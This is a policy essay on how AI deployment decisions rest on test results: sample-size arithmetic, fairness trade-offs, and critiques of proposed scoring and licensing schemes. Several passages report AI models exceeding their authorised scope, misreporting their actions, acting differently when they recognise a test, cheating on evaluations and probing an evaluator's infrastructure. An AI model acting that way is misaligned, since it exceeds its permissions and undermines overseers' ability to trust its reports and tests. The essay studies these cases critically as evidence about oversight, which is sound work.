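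By August 2026 OpenAI considered these rules outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had been due to launch in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it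 had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model with both faults might change five files when asked to change one, and then mention only the one.

This is a clear example of test results stopping a finished product shortly before launch, to the disadvantage of the organisation that ran the tests. The rule OpenAI applied is less clear. The thresholds in its 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities, whereas these evaluations concern how it tends to behave. The reported comparison is with the previous model, not a published pass mark. An outsider who knew the results could not have worked out from the 2025 framework whether OpenAI would release the model.

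The previous model is also a doubtful standard. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just published tests of that model, GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If each new model only had to be no worse than the last, OpenAI could release another that behaved just as badly.

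Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. The company with the best model has a strong financial incentive to release it, users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might be less careful. These are good reasons not to rely on self-restraint. OpenAI refused this time, but one well-publicised refusal does not show how often its leadership has approved a model with doubtful results.

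Outside pressure comes partly from California law, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit this law and an EU code of practice. OpenAI says in it that the company will keep using a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator can therefore hold a company to the commitments in its framework, but the company largely decides what those commitments are and can rewrite them.

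The company also still has the model after a release is refused. The model that accessed external systems in August had not been released, so a rule that covered only release would not have stopped it. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and in mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The refusal was in effect a delay, which a good test should produce if the developer can fix the fault.

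### Which features could other organisations copy?

Waymo develops its driving system and runs the taxi service, so California can judge the product and its use together. With the sepsis alert, the vendor knows the product but it is the hospital that knows the wards, so a regime for such systems would probably need two decisions. An outside body could examine the product once for all its buyers, as the FDA does, and an officer at each hospital could then decide whether to use it there.

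The hospital could borrow most from California for its half. The officer could specify which wards, patients and staffing the permission covers, and the IT department could connect the alert only to records from those wards. If the alert's performance later declined for cancer patients, the officer could switch it off for them and keep it for everyone else. Being able to restrict part of a project makes refusal easier, because a manager who can only approve or end the whole project may tolerate a serious fault to save the rest.

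Organizations could easily add an end date, as in the federal process, and effective challenge, as in banking. Even a small clinic could set a date on which permission lapses unless somebody renews it.

Fast suspension is much harder to copy because the regulator must first learn about the failure. People can see a car in a closed lane, and some film it. A missed case of sepsis can look like ordinary bad luck, and a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Organisations that use such systems would have to look for errors deliberately, for example by checking a random sample of patients the alert did not flag.

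Expert reviewers are scarce, so an outside licence makes most sense for products that many organisations buy and whose errors can kill or seriously injure people. For other high-stakes systems, an internal decision with a fixed limit and real power to refuse deployment would be much better than what most of the frameworks require.

| | Federal information systems | AI medical devices | Driverless cars in California | Bank models | Frontier AI models |
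|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion set in advance | Chosen controls; the official judges the remaining risk | Equivalence to an older device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | No unreasonable risk; minimum test miles | The bank's own thresholds | The developer's own thresholds, partly unpublished |
| Evidence | Assessment of security and privacy controls | The maker's studies, which the FDA reviews | Test miles, incident records and a safety case | Validation, usually before first use | The developer's own tests |
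| Who can refuse | Authorising official | FDA | DMV; a second regulator for passenger service | The bank's managers, or its reviewers if they have the power | The developer's leadership |
| Barrier to unapproved use | Agency rules; denial stops a running system | Sale is illegal, but clinicians can use a device in ways the FDA has not reviewed | Operation is illegal, and limits are built into the car | The bank's own controls | No public access, but the developer can still use the model |
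| What ends permission | End date, or regular review | Recall or withdrawal of approval | Restriction, suspension or revocation, immediately if necessary | The bank's own policy | The developer's decision |
| Main weakness | Paperwork; does not cover accuracy | No comparison with a hospital's present care | Delay; heavy reliance on the company's data | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | The developer judges itself |

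## How much can test results prove before deployment?

Before launch, a system has little or no record of real use, so anyone with the power to refuse it, whether a state regulator or a bank officer, has to rely mostly on test results. Tests measure common failures well. Ruling out rare ones takes thousands of trials, and extra trials don't help if the test cases differ from real use or the system behaves differently during a test.

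### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose a welfare office is considering a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a payment. The chatbot fails if it tells an eligible person that they do not qualify, and the office wants this to happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

Let p be the failure rate that the office wants to rule out. A chatbot that fails at this rate gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent conversations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The office needs enough trials that such a chatbot would get through all of them by luck at most 5% of the time:

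(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a small failure rate p with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p independent trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 trials, or 2,500 hours of work if an expert spends five minutes checking each answer. A test designed to allow one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes only 299 trials without a failure.

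Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic to calculate how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful output is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Kaur compared eight test suites against this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

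Testers can run fewer trials if they look where failures are most likely. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack by that team is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But if the team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, a failed attack would not help testers tell them apart. Testers therefore need estimates of both rates, which they could get by trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

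### A rule for approving or refusing

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a decision rule for buyers who cannot inspect a product's code, such as a telecoms company testing a vendor's network software. The buyer sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the confidence it wants. After testing, it calculates an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, this is the failure rate at which the test would produce this few failures, or fewer, only 5% of the time. The buyer approves the product only if the bound is no higher than the accepted rate. For example, one failure in 300 trials gives a bound of about 1.6%, so a buyer with a 1% limit would not approve the product.

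The buyer also has to define failure carefully. GS and colleagues count a trial as a failure if the software breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, because otherwise software that stopped immediately would have a perfect safety record. Similarly, the welfare chatbot could avoid turning away any eligible person by referring every question to a clerk.

The 95% in this rule protects against approving a bad system, but not against refusing a good one. The table gives the chance of approval under two tests, each with a 1% limit.

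| True failure rate | 299 trials, no failures allowed | 3,000 trials, up to 20 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |

A chatbot with half the permitted failure rate would fail the small test 78% of the time. The larger test nearly solves this problem, but it requires ten times as many trials. An office that can't run that many has to decide whether it is worse to approve a bad chatbot or refuse a good one. If its clerks wrongly turn away 3% of eligible people today, refusing a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% would be a serious mistake, and the office might reasonably accept 80% confidence instead. Kaur recommends setting the required strength of evidence by comparing the harm from a wrong approval with the harm from delay.

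Even when a test has 95% confidence, the chance that an approved system is good enough can be much lower than 95%, because it also depends on how many of the systems tested are good. Suppose the office gives the small test to 100 chatbots, of which 90 fail 1% of the time and ten fail 0.1% of the time. About four or five of the bad ones and seven of the good ones would pass, so more than a third of the approved chatbots would be bad.

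### Trials that are repetitive or untypical

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the welfare office invents 300 claimants and asks about each one in 100 different wordings, for a total of 30,000 conversations. If the chatbot gets a pension rule wrong, it will probably give a pensioner the wrong answer however the question is worded. If the wording never affects whether the answer is right, the 30,000 conversations provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but not one close to 1 in 10,000.

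For less extreme cases, a common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per claimant and ρ is the correlation between results for the same claimant. With 100 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 conversations provide about as much information as 600 independent ones.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a procedure for evaluating AI, shows how much test results depend on the method of counting. Its safety check found no wrongly admitted components among 20, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of such errors, below the 20% limit set in advance. Counting each component separately under different test conditions gave 54 clean results and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper reports that figure only as descriptive, and the decision is based on the 20 components. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation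 Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models that estimate how difficult each test question is and where the variation in scores comes from. An evaluator could use such a model to see whether thousands of results depend on a few questions.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If the office's test leaves out self-employed people, who make up 2% of the chatbot's users, and the chatbot fails in 5% of their conversations, it will fail in at least 1 in 1,000 conversations overall, which is ten times the limit, even if it had no failures in the test.

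A representative sample avoids this but still contains few people from small groups. Among 30,000 typical conversations, about 600 would involve self-employed people. If all 600 went well, the office could rule out only failure rates above about 0.5% for this group, which is 50 times the limit it set for everyone. To protect the group to the same standard, the office would have to test many more self-employed cases than a typical sample contains.

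### Fairness requirements that cannot all hold

A pass mark for fairness has a different problem, which more data cannot solve. The conflict between fairness measures that Alsayed described is often unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that connects four numbers:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a bank whose model flags loan applicants likely to default, the symbols mean:

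- p, the base rate: the share of a group who would default;
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision: the share of flagged applicants who would default;
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of defaulters whom the model misses;
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of reliable applicants whom the model wrongly flags.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants, the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) defaulters. For each of these defaulters, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV reliable applicants. The FPR is the total number of wrongly flagged applicants divided by the number of reliable ones, (1 − p)N.

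Suppose the model has a precision of 0.7 and misses 20% of defaulters in both of two groups, but 30% of the first group would default and only 10% of the second. Out of 10,000 applicants in each group:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,400 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,029 | 343 |
| Reliable applicants | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| False positive rate | 14.7% | 3.8% |

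A reliable applicant in the first group is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although the model is equally precise and misses the same share of defaulters in both groups. The bank could equalise the false positive rates at 14.7% and keep the miss rates equal, but precision in the second group would then fall to about 38%, so most of the people flagged there would be reliable. When base rates differ, almost no realistic model could meet a pass mark that required all three measures to be equal. A perfect model would pass, since it would have no false positives in either group.

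This arithmetic explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that its high-risk scores were about equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, because the two groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white.

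Using different thresholds for different groups shifts the inequality from one measure to another. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), half of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome the model is meant to predict. With a common threshold, the false positive rates are 26.7% for group A and 9.3% for group B. Lowering the threshold for group B makes its false positive rate and miss rate about equal to group A's. But by Chouldechova's identity, precision in group B then falls from 68.5% to about 54%. The lower threshold also flags many people in group B whom the common threshold would have cleared.

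Equal false positive rates are not always a good target either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that making predictions less accurate for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate. The court would then detain some people because of bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest. The rate can also fall because more people who will not reoffend enter the data, even if the court wrongly detains the same people as before. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore has to decide which error does the most harm in this use.

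### From tests to real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of how often OpenAI models would misbehave with the rates after release. To make the forecasts, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they counted the same misbehaviours in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

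Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast, and the real rate would then have been more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, so testing more conversations in the same simulation would not have fixed them.

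The forecasts were usually much closer than this, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They also improved on one of the company's standard tests, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the standard test in seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

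Systems can also do better in use than in testing. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real use. A strict pass mark on those tests might have blocked agents that behaved acceptably. Both studies come from OpenAI and concern its own products, so they provide little evidence of the size or direction of the gap for credit scoring or medical software.

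### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a conventional credit-scoring model, a language model can often tell a test from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In 96% of runs of one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

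A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would otherwise, so the 96% does not show that the test result was wrong. Other evidence suggests that behaviour sometimes does change. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very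 tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line identified the test as a benchmark and also described what it measured.

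In its own audits, Anthropic measures whether models are aware of being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

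This undermines the sample-size formula. If a model fails in 1% of real conversations but almost never when it recognises a test, 30,000 recognisable trials could all pass. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy for all tests, the results are no longer independent, and the information they can provide is limited no matter how many tests are run. Tests based on real conversations, like OpenAI's simulation, are therefore more useful than a larger set of artificial ones.

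### Tuning to the test

When a product's release depends on a test score, its developer has a reason to raise the score even if the product doesn't improve. The simplest way is to keep taking the test. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If a vendor submits 14 equally bad versions and the office tests each on fresh cases, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

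Extending a test after a failure has a similar effect. Suppose the office plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second. Each test would give 95% confidence if the office had chosen it in advance. But under this plan, a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass at some stage about 9% of the time.

The office can prevent both problems by deciding beforehand how many versions and trials to allow. If it expects to test 20 versions, it could require 597 clean trials from each, which keeps the chance of approving any bad version at 5% or less. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same principle to choosing when an AI may send out answers without human review. Experts check a sample of pilot answers, and the method uses the results to test all the candidate rules together. From the rules that pass, it selects the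 one that automates the most work, while limiting the chance that this rule exceeds the permitted error rate.

Reusing the same test cases is risky because a vendor that has seen them can correct those answers without fixing similar mistakes. Keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly helps, but some models now look for hidden answers themselves. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. A pass mark therefore needs a rule, set before testing, for whether such a run counts as a success, a failure or no result.

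AISI's monitor may also miss some cheating attempts, so AISI describes its counts as lower bounds. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an unsolvable cybersecurity test. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert.

### When an imperfect pass mark is worth having

Most of the problems that make tests misleading also affect experienced staff who weigh all the evidence and decide for themselves. An executive who reads the results of 300 trials without a failure has no better evidence about failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 than someone applying a formula, and a model that behaves well only during tests will mislead them both. Without a written limit, the executive can also see the result first and then decide that it is good enough.

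Kaur makes a related argument against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Medical researchers kept running drug trials after early ones missed serious harms, and learned to calculate what a trial of a given size could show. AI developers could similarly work out before a test which claims a clean result would support. This is a good argument for using tests, but it does not show whether decisions made with pass marks would cause less harm than decisions made by experts without them, because Kaur does not compare the two.

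A pass mark is most likely to improve on undocumented judgement when failures are frequent enough to measure, evaluators can recognise them, and the test cases come from real use and are new to the developer. The welfare office could meet these conditions for a failure limit of 1% by drawing 3,000 past applications at random, having specialists confirm the correct outcomes, and withholding the cases from the vendor. It should still compare the chatbot with its clerks.

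The case for relying on test results is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without harm cannot halve the odds that it is the true one. The decision to deploy then has to depend mostly on other evidence, such as targeted attacks or physical limits on what the system can do. A pass mark could even make the decision worse if staff treated a clean score as a reason to skip those checks. The organisation can reduce this danger by treating the pass mark as a minimum, so that a system that fails is not deployed and staff can still refuse one that passes.

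## How would proposed rules turn scores into deployment decisions?

A pass mark applies to one measurement at a time. The welfare office's chatbot might have a low error rate overall but a wide gap between two groups of claimants, and somebody has to judge the two results together. Several recent proposals would do this by rule, either by averaging the results into one score or by requiring a minimum on each. The two most ambitious, by Alsayed and Saparning, have flaws that an organisation would need to fix before using either, and neither reports a trial in a live deployment. An older method, the assurance case, uses a written argument that a reviewer can reject.

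### Averaging four fairness results

Alsayed, who objects that AI governance tends to end with a report, proposes a system called Operational AI Deployment Assurance. It gives each model a score:

Score = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

The four inputs are all worse when they are higher, so the formula subtracts each from 1:

- FDI, the Fairness Disagreement Index, measures how far different fairness measures disagree about the model.
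- ΔFPR is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates.
- ΔFNR is the same gap for false negatives, or misses.
- TSZ measures how quickly the FDI changes when someone adjusts the model's decision threshold.

The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. The system then goes into one of five states. A "deployable" system runs under normal monitoring, and a "restricted" one runs with limits and closer oversight. "Reassessment required" means staff must review the system and its fixes before it continues. "Escalated governance" brings in more senior intervention and restrictions, and "blocked deployment" prevents or suspends use. These states could be useful to a manager because each one comes with an action and they offer more options than yes or no.

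Alsayed tried the method on a face recognition model, using FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The test compared the original model with two versions meant to be fairer. One was trained with balanced batch sampling, which makes the mix of groups more even during training, and the other with focal loss, which gives more weight to the examples the model gets most wrong.

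| | Original model | Balanced batch sampling | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| Average miss rate | 42.9% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| FDI | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| ΔFPR | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.304 |
| ΔFNR | 0.694 | 0.424 | 0.701 |
| TSZ | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Published score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Published state | Escalated governance | Restricted | Reassessment required |

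The published scores do not follow from the formula. Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and does not list them. Equal weights reproduce the original model's 0.48 but not the other two scores, and no single set of weights can produce both 0.48 and 0.71.

To see why, compare the original model with the one trained by balanced sampling. The FDI and ΔFNR terms each improve by 0.27, the TSZ term by 0.14 and the ΔFPR term by about 0.10. The published score rises by 0.23. If w is the combined weight on FDI and ΔFNR, the other two terms can add at most 0.14(1 − w), so:

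0.27w + 0.14(1 − w) ≥ 0.23, which gives w ≥ 0.69

But FDI and ΔFNR are the original model's two worst results, contributing only 0.32 and 0.31 per unit of weight. With at least 69% of the weight on them, its score could not exceed 0.44, and even the best weights give only about 0.41. Rounding is too small to explain the difference from 0.48. Alsayed may have used different weights for different models, but then the scores would not be comparable.

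Even with a correct score, no one would know what to do, because Alsayed gives no cut-offs between the five states. One table in the paper matches the states to ranges between 0.20 and 0.90, but these ranges are for the model's decision threshold, not the score. A reader who mistook them for score cut-offs would put both retrained models in a harsher state than Alsayed does.

The focal loss result is the most worrying. That model is less accurate than the original, misses more faces and has a slightly wider gap in misses between groups, but it moved to a milder state. Only the FDI and TSZ inputs improved, so the model got credit because its fairness measures disagreed less, although none of the errors in the table had become less common. The score leaves out accuracy and average error rates. A model that missed 90% of faces in every group would have the best possible ΔFNR, zero.

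The FDI has problems of its own. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) defines it as the average difference between pairs of measures, based half on their values and half on how they rank the groups. It has no fixed upper limit, and the paper reports values as high as 1.14, for which 1 − FDI is negative. The published definition also lacks a step to reverse measures such as accuracy, for which higher is better, so the FDI can be high even when the measures agree almost perfectly. In the paper's four-group example, accuracy, false positives and misses all put the groups in the same order from best to worst. The printed formula gives an FDI of about 0.91 for those figures, but about 0.02 when accuracy is replaced with the error rate.

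Even if all these problems were fixed, the score would describe only the model. The sepsis alert would get the same score and the same state at Hospitals A and B, although it would help patients at A and harm them at B.

### What a total can hide

Averages cause similar trouble in CORTEX, the scoring system from Muhammad and colleagues. It covers 29 kinds of AI failure, from leaked personal data to discrimination, and rates each for likelihood (L) and impact (I) on scales from 0 to 5. It then converts the two ratings into a number between 0 and 1:

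U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25)

U makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from ratings of the setting's sensitivity, the level of governance, technical exposure, public exposure and residual risk. A score of 0.85 or more is "critical", and 0.70 to 0.84 is "high".

Muhammad and colleagues demonstrate this on a hypothetical public chatbot. Its five other ratings contribute 0.438 to the score, whatever the failure. A failure with the highest possible likelihood and impact adds 0.333, for a total of 0.770, so no failure of this chatbot could be rated "critical". With the ratings they suggest for a diagnostic tool in healthcare, a failure with a likelihood of zero would score 0.56, which is "moderate". Oddly, an organisation with externally audited AI policies also gets a higher governance rating than one without, which raises the risk score.

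These flaws matter less if a team only wants to decide which risk to work on first, the main use Muhammad and colleagues describe. They would matter a great deal if a hospital had a rule that said "do not deploy anything critical".

A total score can also improve while the most serious risk stays the same. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) assessed how easily attackers could use various techniques against five open-source AI projects. They then recalculated the results as if each project had strengthened the same set of safeguards. The total fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, but the most serious single risk did not change because it depended on safeguards outside that set. An attacker needs only one way in, so a manager who saw only the totals could easily approve a system that was just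 as vulnerable as before to the most serious attack.

### Requiring a minimum on everything

Proposed rules usually prevent a good result from making up for a dangerous one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) keeps an overall score but adds "hard blocks" for problems such as a critical safety failure, to avoid "averaging away a non negotiable defect". In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which covers AI that answers questions from a set of documents, one blocked test case blocks the whole release.

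Saparning applies this idea to a full licensing scheme, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score. An assessor would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | A high value, as defined, is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Bad |
| Alignment | How well the system follows its intended goals, professional norms and regulations | Good |
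| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination and lost jobs | Bad |
| Control | Reliability of human override and shutdown | Good |
| Auditability | Completeness of logs and records | Good |

The rule for high-risk uses is to approve the deployment if every dimension reaches its threshold and deny it otherwise. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each dimension's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. The assessment covers the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, its shutdown controls and its intended use. Hospitals A and B could therefore get different decisions for the same alert, which could not happen with Alsayed's score.

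But as printed, the rule would approve dangerous systems and refuse safe ones. Suppose every threshold is 70. An alert with a risk of 95 out of 100 would pass on that dimension, and one with a risk of 10 would fail. Externality has the same problem. Saparning probably intends a high score to mean "safe" on all five dimensions, because in a later passage a certificate is suspended when the system's risk score falls below its threshold. But Saparning never says so, and the paper's definitions imply the opposite.

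Using 100 − Risk and 100 − Externality fixes this. The reversal also matters for the confidence intervals. If the alert's risk is 20, with an interval from 10 to 35, its safety score is 80, with an interval from 65 to 90. It should fail a threshold of 70, because its risk could plausibly be as high as 35, which gives a safety score of only 65. Someone who forgot to reverse the scale would check the lower bound of the risk, 10, mistaking the most optimistic figure for the cautious one.

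Converting evidence into a number is a harder problem. Saparning says the ratings come from verifiable evidence and standard tests, but does not explain how five missed cases of sepsis a year become a risk of 20 rather than 60. Externality is even harder to rate, because an assessor would have to put discrimination and lost jobs on the same scale. Two assessors could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the alert passed.

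Minimums can also be too strict. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 59% of the time. Rules can soften this by allowing conditional approval. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for authorising robots, gives an illustrative case of a robot used with patients that scores 920 on one safety dimension but 720 on handling unfamiliar situations, where the minimum is 750. The robot gets conditional authorisation and works under closer supervision. Saparning also allows approval with conditions, such as a compulsory human veto.

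### Who would issue the certificate?

An approved deployment would receive a digitally signed certificate stating what the system may be used for, which version of the rules applied, any conditions and an expiry date. The certificate would also contain a hash of the evidence file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence turned out to be wrong or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate's status online.

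As written, this proposal would come close to producing a complete, binding deployment decision. The thresholds are set before the assessment, missing evidence prevents approval, and permission can end. A hospital's IT department could configure its network to reject any AI product without a valid certificate.

The signatures and hashes protect less than Saparning suggests. They can show that nobody has changed a test report since the assessor sealed it, but not that the report was true. Saparning claims that a mismatched hash would expose a fake audit, but the hash would match if a vendor invented its results before submitting them. To catch that kind of fraud, somebody has to repeat some of the tests.

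It is also unclear who would run the scheme. The thresholds are supposed to reflect the risk tolerance in each country's laws, but the EU's AI Act, for example, sets no such figures. Regulators would have to set a figure for every type of use, the difficult decision that NIST left to deployers. Saparning refers to a "certifying authority" without naming one, and expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems. Insurers have a reason to avoid expensive accidents, but less reason to care about a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan and never sues.

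Saparning also describes control of certification as a source of "economic rents" and market power. A private issuer paid by applicants would earn more by approving more of them, and could lose customers to a more lenient rival. A public body would avoid the worst of these conflicts of interest, but it would need expert staff, who are already scarce.

### Rules without a score

Firm rules do not require a score. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) breaks a deployment into separate claims and labels each one supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about an error rate counts as supported only if it passes a test like CORE-RL's, with a limit set beforehand. The possible decisions are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, fix the system or stop using it.

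Eight rules connect the claims to the decision. For example, an organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Any approval must then come from someone other than the evaluator or the business owner. The organisation must also name a tested safeguard that prevents the harm from reaching people, even if it launches to only 5% of users.

Under these rules, Hospital C would keep the alert off. Its board set no measurable limit, so no evidence could support the claim that the alert misses few enough cases.

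At Hospital A, this caution has the same drawback as a strict margin of safety. The trial included too few cancer patients to rule out more than six missed cases a year, so the claim is unresolved, and on a strict reading the hospital would have to leave a helpful alert off. It could avoid this by instead claiming from the start that the alert will lead to fewer missed cases than the present checks alone, for which the evidence is strong. Srivastava asks organisations to measure harm against a baseline, but does not state in the eight rules that an improvement on present practice is enough. The rules do allow exceptions with a written reason, an approver and an end date.

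### Assurance cases

An assurance case is the general form of the safety case that California requires for driverless cars. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains, a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. A short one for Hospital A might look like this:

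- **Claim:** over the next year, adding the alert to nurses' present checks on adult general wards will lead to fewer missed cases of sepsis than the checks alone.
- **Argument:** the alert catches most of the cases that nurses miss, nurses can respond to its warnings in time, and they will continue their own checks.
- **Evidence:** a year's trial in which the alert caught 180 of 200 cases, timed drills on two wards, and the staffing plan.

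The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. An obvious one is that nurses may check patients less carefully once they have the alert. The trial cannot rule this out, because ward staff never saw the warnings. A reviewer with the power to reject the case could do so until the hospital has tried the alert on one ward and counted how often nurses still do their checks. None of the scores above would have revealed this gap, because they combine only the results of tests that somebody ran.

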